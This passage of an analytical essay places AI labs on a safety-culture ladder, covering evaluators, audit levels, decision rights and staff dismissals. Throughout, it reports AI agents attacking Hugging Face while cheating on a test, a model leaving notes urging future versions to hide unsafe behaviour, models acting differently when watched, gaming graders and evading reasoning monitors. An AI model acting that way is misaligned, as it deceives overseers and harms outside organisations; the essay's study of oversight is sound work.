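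According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, part of the difficulty was that two aims conflicted. OpenAI wanted the model to keep working when a task became hard, which customers value, but a persistent model is more likely to continue when it should stop and ask for permission. The company could have released the more persistent model and dealt with the complaints later, as it would have under the approach Robinson criticizes.

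The timing of OpenAI's decision weakens the case. The decision became public on September 28, eight days after another OpenAI model got around limits on its internet access. GPT-6.1 Astra was not involved in that incident, and OpenAI found Astra's faults through testing. Still, nobody can say whether the same test results would have stopped a launch in the spring, before the company's failures were in the news.

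OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra therefore set OpenAI back by at most about seven weeks, during which customers still had GPT-6 Astra. The public also has little evidence beyond OpenAI's own account of what went wrong. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the original report did not identify them.

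### Research on the labs' own failures

Both labs publish research that makes their models look bad, though many companies would keep such findings to themselves. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users.

OpenAI has also worked on such problems with Apollo Research, an organization that studies whether AI models deceive the people who oversee them. Apollo describes the joint work in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The researchers tested whether OpenAI's training against scheming held up under pressure and showed that models behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated. They also found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can come to favor whatever the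 grader (the system that scores them) seems to reward over what the user asked for.

A proactive company looks for weaknesses and fixes them, but the repairs have lagged behind the research. Apollo and OpenAI began publishing on scheming in 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had been studying how models game their instructions, but it had not secured the test environments where they might do so.

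OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra knowing that the model had a weakness. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had become better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and, under adversarial conditions, could sometimes evade the monitors that check that reasoning for misbehavior. OpenAI's tests also indicated that Astra respected safety restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the company could argue that the model was safer overall. But OpenAI was relying more heavily than before on monitoring to catch the remaining violations.

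Mowshowitz says in thezvi that such reports are good but describe deep problems. He adds that Robinson was the lead writer of Astra's system card, where the company reported its test results. A lab can have an honest reporting team whose findings don't change enough of what the rest of the company does.

This kind of research has led to one fix. OpenAI now puts models through an alignment evaluation, and a bad result can block a model from internal use, well before launch. OpenAI introduced the evaluation for Astra, after the Hugging Face attack.

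### Outside evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Labs had used outside testers before, and OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. But Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

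Anthropic carried out its pledge first. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a METR team had begun work. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and a level of access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block what they publish, but it can ask them to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

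Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a lab should evaluate it. Accenture's findings will therefore carry less weight than METR's, especially if they are favorable.

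Six people are also very few for a company like Anthropic. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. But Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that banks get whole teams and that the process has decades of experience behind it. He expects the METR researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and he would treat the arrangement as a pilot.

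OpenAI followed on November 16 with embedded assessments by four organizations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

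These terms are narrower than what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

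The limits on conversation are especially damaging to assessments of safety culture. An assessor can study a training run without talking to staff, but needs to talk to them to learn how managers receive bad news. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo won the right to say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, and OpenAI may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavorable.

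Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but thinks it does not meet Altman's pledge. He writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it. No law required the program, but OpenAI was under considerable pressure. Around the time of the announcement, California sued the company, citing 80 incidents that the state said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had also signed a White House accord in September that committed it to independent assessments.

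In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, says that outside testers can't change a company's behavior by themselves. She wants companies to be required to fix the problems testers find, and warns that the evaluations could otherwise become "a checkbox exercise". On the safety culture ladder, that would make them another calculative procedure.

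### Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developers

Outside OpenAI and Anthropic, the public evidence is thinner and is mostly proposals and promises. In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body to test advanced models, similar to the one that oversees stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht cites a CNN report that the essay prompted talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic before the alarm of September. Hassabis may therefore have been proactive. But Google's Gemini had reportedly compromised three companies in May, so his proposal may have come after an incident that the public did not yet know about.

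The evidence for Meta is its written commitments and its signature on the White House accord. Among Chinese developers, the best candidate for proactive work is Z.ai's safety research. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, proposed in September that the leading American labs and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release. That would improve on the 2025 exchange, which covered only models already in use, but so far it is only a proposal, which takes a company little effort to make.

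### Different cultures inside one company

A single rung would be misleading for a lab where one part looks for safety problems and another doesn't. Anthropic seems to be such a lab, based on Mowshowitz's account. He contrasts its technical staff with colleagues who, he says, expect to muddle through and think every safety problem is an ordinary one. He considers even the technical staff's understanding of the difficulties badly insufficient.

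This is one observer's impression. He does not report how many people he spoke to, and employees who seek out a writer on AI risk are probably more worried about it than their colleagues.

Anthropic's published work is at least consistent with what he describes. Samuel Bowman is the first author of both the report on OpenAI's models and the pilot sabotage report, so two of the best examples of Anthropic looking for problems come partly from one person. In the paper on the exchange, he and his colleagues call better testing a top priority of their Alignment Science team, not of the company as a whole. Meanwhile, whoever set up the cybersecurity tests left them open to the internet.

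OpenAI may be similarly divided. Its staff found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra and persuaded the company not to release it, in the same month that a shut-off failed during a training run. Mowshowitz believes that OpenAI's cultural problems run deeper than Anthropic's, but individual teams can't be reliably compared from the public record.

### Commercial motives and the actions that survive

Both companies had financial reasons to look careful. In August 2026 they were preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out, and investors worry about a company whose models break into other people's computers. But a business motive does not make an action less proactive, because Hudson's ladder describes how a company deals with hazards. An oil company that prevents explosions also saves money. The motive does matter for predicting what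 a lab will do when safety is no longer profitable.

These objections are weakest against the restriction of Mythos Preview. Anthropic acted on its own tests, before any known attack using the model, and used the delay to get software fixed. This is true even though the partners' fees and the publicity made the restriction less of a sacrifice.

The cross-company tests and METR's reviews also still count as evidence that the labs look for weaknesses and let outsiders contradict them. They are weaker evidence that the labs fix those weaknesses, because the models involved were already on the market. GPT-6.1 Astra counts too, but with a larger reservation. OpenAI gave up a launch over faults that had not yet harmed the public, but after the summer's incidents, a bad launch would have been unusually damaging to the company.

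Published research is weaker evidence of a proactive culture when a lab releases a system with a weakness that its own research described, as OpenAI did with Astra's reasoning. The evaluator programs don't yet support placing either lab at the proactive level, because both labs adopted them after their agents broke into other organizations. METR's access at Anthropic could become better evidence if METR reports a weakness that nobody has exploited and Anthropic delays something to fix it.

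## The case against assigning a rung from outside

Anyone who calls the labs reactive, calculative or partly proactive relies mostly on documents that the labs wrote and on incidents that happened to become public. A skeptic can object that this is too little evidence, and that a single rung is the wrong kind of answer for a large company with many different hazards. Better access would remove only the first objection, since even an auditor who had read everything might find that no single rung fits.

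### What the labs choose to publish

A company's public documents are the easiest evidence to find and the easiest for the company to shape. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analyzed 75 public safety documents from three companies that make AI chatbots. They found that the companies present themselves as proactive stewards of AI while limiting outside oversight, and that they spread responsibility among themselves, users and governments without making clear who is accountable. Their method, critical discourse analysis, looks for ways language supports the powerful, so it was likely to produce findings like these. It also can't show whether a company's conduct matches its words. Still, the findings suggest that proactive language on a lab's website is mainly evidence of how the lab wants to be seen.

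An omission from a document is just as hard to interpret. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere 0% for speak-up culture because its framework doesn't cover the subject, and 10% for risk culture because Cohere states there that it has a "security-first culture". Cohere would get the same scores whether it had an excellent system for reporting concerns or none at all.

*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a more specific complaint, made by two researchers at GovAI, a think tank, at a briefing on September 29, 2026. One of them, Alan Chan, said that models inside the labs haven't necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents, though he did not name one. The companies' own statements support his point in two cases. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards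 off during the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said its models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they broke into three organizations.

Switching safeguards off for a test can be good practice. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do it too, because a model's refusal of a dangerous request doesn't show whether it could have carried the request out. The labs' mistake was to run unprotected models in environments that did not contain them. Chan's point that published evaluations may not reflect how models are actually used is the more troubling part of the complaint for someone trying to place a lab on the ladder. The evaluations may describe a company's products fairly well but provide little information about its laboratory, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running.

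### Two labs with the same number of incidents

Labs differ in how often they notice and report incidents. This limits the value of incidents as evidence, even though they seem better than documents because companies don't plan them.

At each of two hypothetical labs, Alder and Birch, agents get into other organizations' systems a total of 20 times in one year. The victims notice and announce a fifth of these intrusions. Of the rest, Alder publishes three-quarters and Birch publishes an eighth. The following year, Alder has half as many incidents and still publishes three-quarters of those the victims miss, while nothing changes at Birch.

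| | Birch, both years | Alder, first year | Alder, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Announced by victims | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Published by the lab | 2 of the other 16 | 12 of the other 16 | 6 of the other 8 |
| Known to the public | 6 | 16 | 8 |

In the first year, Alder and Birch have the same record, but Alder looks almost three times as dangerous. In the second year, Alder has half as many incidents and still looks worse. Since openness about bad news is a mark of the upper rungs, a reader who ranks the labs by public incidents will probably rank the lab with the better culture lower.

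An outsider could partly correct for this by counting only the incidents that victims announced, because that number doesn't depend on the lab's candor. The counts would be 4 each in the first year and 2 against 4 in the second, and both comparisons would be correct. If victims were known to notice a fifth of intrusions, multiplying by five would recover the true totals. But nobody knows the real fraction, and it must vary with the type of incident, since a victim is more likely to notice an outage than a copied list of files. With numbers this small, chance alone could also produce 2 announcements at one lab and 6 at the other.

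Birch may have little to publish because it never searches its logs, not because it is hiding anything. xAI had no part in the best-known incidents of 2026, which might mean that its agents are safer or only that it searches and reports less. OpenAI is searching months of old records, and every incident it finds and discloses will lengthen its public list. Brundage and colleagues warn that hostile press coverage of reported incidents could give developers a reason to obscure safety information. Alder's managers, for example, may decide to publish less if they notice that Birch gets better headlines.

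This bias affects the number of incidents we see more than it affects the evidence of how labs respond to them, so the case for calling the labs reactive still partly holds. But outsiders mostly see responses to failures that became public. When an engineer finds a weakness and fixes it before anything happens, the fix usually goes unreported. The public record therefore underrepresents proactive work and tends to make any lab look more reactive than it is.

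### Mistaking a part of a company for the whole

Giving an auditor some inside access does not solve the problem, because the auditor can assess one part of a company correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it.

An auditor may test the flagship product and miss a riskier internal tool with wider permissions, a problem called portfolio blindness. The product may also become more dangerous after the audit, even with the same model, if the company adds a tool or loosens a filter. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but help with it when software breaks the task into many steps. Finally, a company may protect its public service well but its model weights badly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model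 without any of the service's safeguards.

The description of portfolio blindness was published in January 2026, and the Hugging Face attack in July fits it closely. An auditor who tested only OpenAI's released models in June might have correctly found them well protected, but learned nothing about the unreleased agents that carried out the attack. Someone who judged the company's culture by the team that prepares its releases could similarly miss problems elsewhere in the company.

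### How much access an auditor would need

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how far they can rely on an audit. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, and their dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments.

| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditor sees of the organization | What can still escape notice | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
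| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Organization chart, written statements, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Decision records, past incidents, interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
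| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision; all relevant staff; internal messages about safety | Extremely sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with several independent teams and short-notice inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

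Auditors first assess safety culture across the company at AAL-3. At AAL-2, they ask staff how decisions are made in practice, which touches on culture, but they assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of any frontier lab's safety culture, and they counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. The METR researchers who have worked inside Anthropic since October 2026 probably see much more than that review covered, but their job is to assess the risks from Anthropic's models. If a confident judgment of culture requires AAL-3, no outsider has yet been able to make one.

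The paper mentions the ladder only in a footnote, in a discussion of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The footnote lists the five stages. It says auditors of frontier AI companies should check not only whether safety policies exist but also whether the culture actively seeks out "latent pathogens" (weaknesses that stay hidden until something triggers them) and "error traps" (situations that make mistakes likely) before these cause harm.

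The footnote does not place any lab on the ladder. Its question, whether people look for hidden weaknesses, is also narrower than which rung a lab is on. An auditor could answer it with examples, without deciding whether the lab's communication, training and incentives all belong on the same rung.

### Culture as something a company can't install

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) give grounds for the second objection in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They study disasters such as Challenger and Chernobyl, and warn that a safety culture "is not an instrument to be deployed". They write that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system that a company can install. In their view, culture grows out of a company's history and distribution of power, so the same practice can work in one place and do nothing in another.

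Some engineering teams appoint a person to argue against their plans. But in experiments, appointed devil's advocates have had limited effects when their dissent wasn't authentic or when the rest of the group saw it as a formality. An assessor who gives a lab credit for having such a role may be rewarding something that doesn't change the lab's decisions.

Silicon Valley Bank had the formal systems of a calculative company. Its risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds. The bank then changed core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, it sold bonds at a loss, and the sales set off the run that destroyed it. An outsider who knew only that the bank had a risk department, a model and a stress test would have thought well of it.

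Kroll and colleagues criticize people who try to build safety out of cultural components. That criticism still allows for describing a culture, and they describe several themselves, including organizations that suppress bad news and ones that work in a permanent rush. Their argument is much stronger against using a rung as a target. They discuss symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts the appearance of safety without changing its core practices. If a government bought AI only from labs on the proactive rung, the labs would have a strong incentive to produce the committees and paperwork that assessors look for.

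### One company on several rungs

A company can also handle one hazard very differently from another. Kroll and colleagues point out that large technology platforms keep their services running very reliably. They use a discipline called site reliability engineering, in which staff rehearse failures, study them without hiding bad news, and agree in advance how much disruption to tolerate. It accepts some failure, so it would be a poor model for preventing a catastrophe. Still, it suggests that a company could be near the top of the ladder at preventing outages and near the bottom at controlling its agents.

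A placement of OpenAI by function might look like this in mid-November 2026. Each rung is inferred from the evidence beside it, and no source assigns it.

| Function | Rung | Evidence | What would change the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing biological misuse | Calculative, at least on paper | The framework sets capability thresholds and requires safeguards | Records showing that managers ignored a test result, or that staff searched for dangers the framework doesn't list |
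| Controlling its own agents during training and tests | Reactive | OpenAI tightened controls after the July attack, and an automatic shut-off failed in September | A long period in which staff find and repair weaknesses before outsiders are affected |
| Checking how a new model behaves before release | Partly proactive | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over faults found in its own tests | Another launch in which managers knew of similar faults and went ahead |

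Averaging the three rows would hide the one that matters most. Excellent controls on biological misuse by customers do not help if the company's own agents escape from a test, nor does a well-protected public service help once someone has stolen the weights.

Evidence could support a separate rung for each function within a company, because people who work on the same hazard usually share procedures, managers and a history of incidents. Two teams with the same job may still have different habits.

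### Whether a rough placement is still useful

A defender of the ladder can accept most of these objections and still want the table. A regulator with only a few inspectors has to choose where to send them, and the second row is a reason to start with OpenAI's test environments. An employee who knows her company tends to act only after harm occurs might put a warning in writing and ask for a reply by a certain date. Investors have to estimate the chance of another costly incident whether or not anyone assigns the company a rung. Without one, they would probably rely on the company's reputation, which depends on the same patchy evidence and comes with no explanation.

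Such a placement needs a date, because labs change quickly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. For culture, they suggest a fresh assessment once or twice a year, with extra reviews after major events. OpenAI added new safety reviews in November, so a judgment made in September about its agents already needs to be reassessed.

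The reply is weakest on how people will use the result. Headline writers will shorten "reactive on its own agents, as of November, on public evidence" to "reactive". Publishing placements could also reward Birch for its silence. Brundage and colleagues offer a partial remedy borrowed from financial auditing, which is that an auditor should draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. This is fair where the auditor has an agreed right to ask, but it would be much harsher on a lab that had only ignored a voluntary questionnaire.

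### Inside evidence that would settle a placement

An auditor could begin by comparing the lab's internal list of incidents and near misses with the public record, which would give the lab's disclosure rate. It would also show that Alder and Birch had the same number of events to disclose, provided that both had looked equally hard for them. A lab that kept no such list could hardly claim to be above the reactive rung.

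The auditor could then take a random sample of warnings staff had raised and trace each one through messages, decision logs and board minutes. The sample has to be random because a lab asked for examples will offer its best ones. At a reactive lab, nobody would have acted on most of the warnings until something went wrong. At a calculative lab, staff would have filed and closed them on time, often without anyone checking whether the fix worked. The records of a proactive lab would show that it changed plans and spent money before any harm occurred, including in some cases where the worry turned out to be unfounded.

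Records leave out what people were afraid to write down, so the auditor would also need to hear from staff. In internal surveys cited by Brundage and colleagues, 39% of the Boeing employees who certified aircraft on the regulator's behalf felt undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. A similar anonymous survey at an AI lab, with results for each function, would probably do more to settle the lab's rung than any document it has published. Brundage and colleagues also list casual conversations and attendance at meetings as forms of access, which would help because staff can't easily rehearse for them.

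Logs of what the agents did are hard to interpret reliably because they are so large that investigators use AI tools to read them. Chan called the tools used on the agents' logs "super, super unreliable", according to Gioino. But a judgment about culture depends more on what people did once they knew of a problem, and the records of that are far smaller.

Permission to raise a concern does not prevent an accident, so Kroll and colleagues say auditors should check whether the company agreed beforehand that a concern of that kind would decide the matter, or whether managers reopened the argument every time someone raised one.

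## Whether safety staff can stop a launch or a training run

Whether a safety concern stops a launch or a training run depends on who has the authority to act on it. At a calculative company, safety staff measure risks and give advice, which a manager with a launch date to meet can reject. At a proactive company, safety takes priority over production, so an objection from safety staff changes the decision. Hudson does not define the rungs by decision rights, so this is only one way of applying his descriptions to a lab. It works less well near the top of the ladder, where a generative company may not need to give its small safety department a veto because the managers in charge of a project would stop it themselves.

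Safety staff's formal authority can differ from their real influence. An adviser whose advice managers always follow has more power than an officer who is afraid to use her veto. The labs' frameworks describe only formal authority, so an outsider also has to look at what happened when somebody objected to a launch or a training run.

### Who decides on paper

The large labs run most of their own tests but send the results to different places. OpenAI sends its results to its Safety Advisory Group, the most developed advisory body at any of the labs, which Stelling and colleagues gave 90%, the highest score for an advisory committee. But OpenAI's leaders are "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks", and they can decide without the group. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the group.

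OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can review company leaders' decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The directors can therefore stop a launch, but safety staff can only recommend stopping it.

Anthropic gives a safety official a share in the decision. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "make the ultimate determination", and the officer's duties include approving training decisions as well as launches. This is the closest any of the five labs comes to giving safety staff a veto, though the wording leaves unclear what happens if the two disagree. Stelling and colleagues also could not tell whether the officer makes decisions or checks them, and an officer who did both would be reviewing their own work.

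Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, received the reports on capabilities and safeguards. The trust also saw deployment decisions, and the feedback on them, before launch. Stelling and colleagues describe the trust as informed and consulted, which is less than the power to stop a launch or a training run. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may have changed some of these details.

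Google DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils, but version 3.0 mentions only an "appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

| Lab | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision | What the board hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders | The board | Its safety committee can demand reports |
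| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Staff and outside experts, when asked | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not spelled out | Reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | An unnamed "governance function" | Unclear | Unclear | Not spelled out |
| Meta | Leaders from several disciplines | A leadership team | Not spelled out | Not spelled out |
| xAI | Not spelled out | Unclear | Not spelled out | No formal reports |

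Meta scored 75% for its rules on when a model may proceed, the same as OpenAI and Anthropic, but it described almost no one who could challenge the people applying those rules. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. If that is right, xAI has few safety staff it could give any authority to.

The rules mostly cover launches, although the Hugging Face attack showed that a model can do harm before anyone decides whether to release it. OpenAI's Critical threshold and the powers of Anthropic's officer also cover training, but the Future of Life Institute still had to urge OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before, rather than after, its staff use a model widely.

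### Risk officers and auditors

Banks and nuclear operators separate the people who take risks from the people who check them. A risk officer, who has no product of her own to launch, can challenge managers, and internal auditors examine whether the controls work as management believes. Stelling and colleagues looked for both roles in the labs' frameworks and found little of either.

Eight of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% each for similar roles. On internal audit, seven companies scored 0%, including OpenAI and Meta. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, while Anthropic scored 25% and Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10% each.

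Only G42 had a formal management committee for risk, whose members include its head of technology risk and its general counsel. Such cases call for caution because, according to Stelling and colleagues, a company with less capable models is under less pressure to carry out its commitments, so it can more easily write ambitious ones.

A lab may also have auditors that its framework doesn't mention. If it has no auditors, a board that wants to know whether test results affect launch decisions has to ask the managers who made those decisions.

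### Objections on record

OpenAI has stopped a launch or a training run over safety findings at least twice. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, and staff halted the training run of September 20 when the automatic shut-off failed. The second case shows that somebody at OpenAI could end a run in an emergency, which takes less authority than holding back a finished product that customers are waiting for. The public has not learned whether a manager wanted to go ahead and gave way in either case, or when Anthropic decided not to put Mythos Preview on general sale, so it is unclear whether these decisions tested anyone's authority.

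The best-known test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board, which had more formal power than any safety team, dismissed Sam Altman. The company quickly rehired him, and three directors focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, lost their seats. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that this "sort of sealed the deal" and that safety-focused people were being pushed to the margins, though he conceded that he had no access to what happened behind the scenes. The dispute was over who should run the company, not a particular launch, but it gives later directors reason to doubt they could win a fight with management.

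In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which had worked on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. Jan Leike made his complaint about "shiny products" when he left that month. These events are weak evidence of who has authority at OpenAI now. At most, they show that leading a team with a prominent mission did not give Leike enough influence to make him stay.

A more recent dispute, from February 2026, is hard to interpret. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". It also said her dismissal was unrelated to "any issue she raised while working at the company" (CNN, 2026). Even if OpenAI's account is true, her colleagues will have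 seen one of the few people known to have objected to a launch lose her job soon afterwards.

There is no public case at any of the five labs of a safety team stopping a launch or training run that a senior manager wanted to go ahead. Such cases would rarely become public, since neither side gains much from telling the press, so their absence is only weak evidence that safety staff lose these disputes.

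### Headcounts and the standing of safety staff

People with little time or seniority will find it hard to use whatever authority they have. The labs don't publish how many employees work on safety, so outsiders estimate the number. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that investment in safety jobs looked like "a rounding error" beside the money spent on making AI more powerful. She asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to count safety staff using LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm found 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3% of more than 11,000 employees.

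Glass.ai counted generously by including temporary fellows and people who report bugs for a reward, but it probably missed safety staff whose profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the figures too low but declined to give their own.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 30 full-time technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Of the 373 people Glass.ai counted, 119 were at Anthropic and 254 were at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI combined. These figures are so far apart that the two sources must define safety staff differently. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* looks at published research instead, and finds that OpenAI does better than its reputation suggests and is improving. Its margins of error are wide, and its results also depend on what each lab allows its researchers to publish.

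Even an exact headcount of safety staff would not show where a lab stands on the ladder. Anthropic replied to Olson that safety was part of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function". Hudson describes a generative company the same way, but a company with too few safety staff would probably say this too. A better measure would be how many launches each safety employee has to review and how long before launch she sees the results.

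OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to deal with catastrophic risks. In July 2024 it reassigned the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the post by April 2025 and announced that he was now "an intern" on a healthcare team. OpenAI then spread the work across several teams and put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, whose chair changes every year.

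OpenAI defended the rotation as a way to combine experience with fresh perspectives. But a chair who will soon need another job in the company may hesitate to refuse a launch that senior colleagues want, and she has less time to build the reputation that would lead them to accept a refusal.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had worked on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, which depends on models writing out their reasoning in a form people can read. They had warned colleagues about new model designs that could be more capable but harder to understand.

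OpenAI suspected three of its safety researchers of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* says the inquiry began after a September article described Astra's design. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called them to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

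OpenAI's research leaders said the decision to fire three safety researchers had nothing to do with safety concerns. They said they had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described, but did not say what it was. They also promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. Their statement appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

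Korbak says OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that talking to METR was his job because he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denies leaking anything. In a joint letter, the three say he removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

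In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that the reasons looked like pretexts because each researcher got a different one, in meetings held at the same hour. The suspicion is fair, but a company might also act this way if it had found one leak involving three people and its lawyers had told it to say little. Lab secrets are valuable, and a safety researcher who gives them away has broken a legitimate rule.

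OpenAI had also tolerated plenty of criticism before October. While working there, Balesni publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Both posts appear in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, where Mowshowitz predicts that people will now speak less freely, whatever the truth turns out to be.

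He is probably right, because OpenAI's remaining staff can't tell what would get them dismissed. Engineers know how to avoid leaking, but those who hear that someone lost his job over how he spoke to METR may avoid METR altogether. OpenAI could reduce this damage without publishing its secrets by showing the evidence to an outside reviewer, who would say only whether it supported the dismissals.

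An earlier dispute of this kind came in April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks, as Woo and Palazzolo reported for The Information. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked on safety, and the other had spent time on the safety team. Aschenbrenner says he had shared a memo with outside researchers after removing anything confidential. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, the only line OpenAI objected to was about planning for AGI in 2027–2028. The two disputes could mean that OpenAI punishes safety staff for talking, or that safety staff talk to outsiders more often than other employees do. We would need to know how OpenAI treats leaks by its product teams to tell which.

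Punishing people for reporting bad news is a mark of the pathological rung, but the dispute is too unclear to place OpenAI there. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but that has not happened. In November the company included METR in its embedded assessments, though on narrow terms.

### What the rules protect

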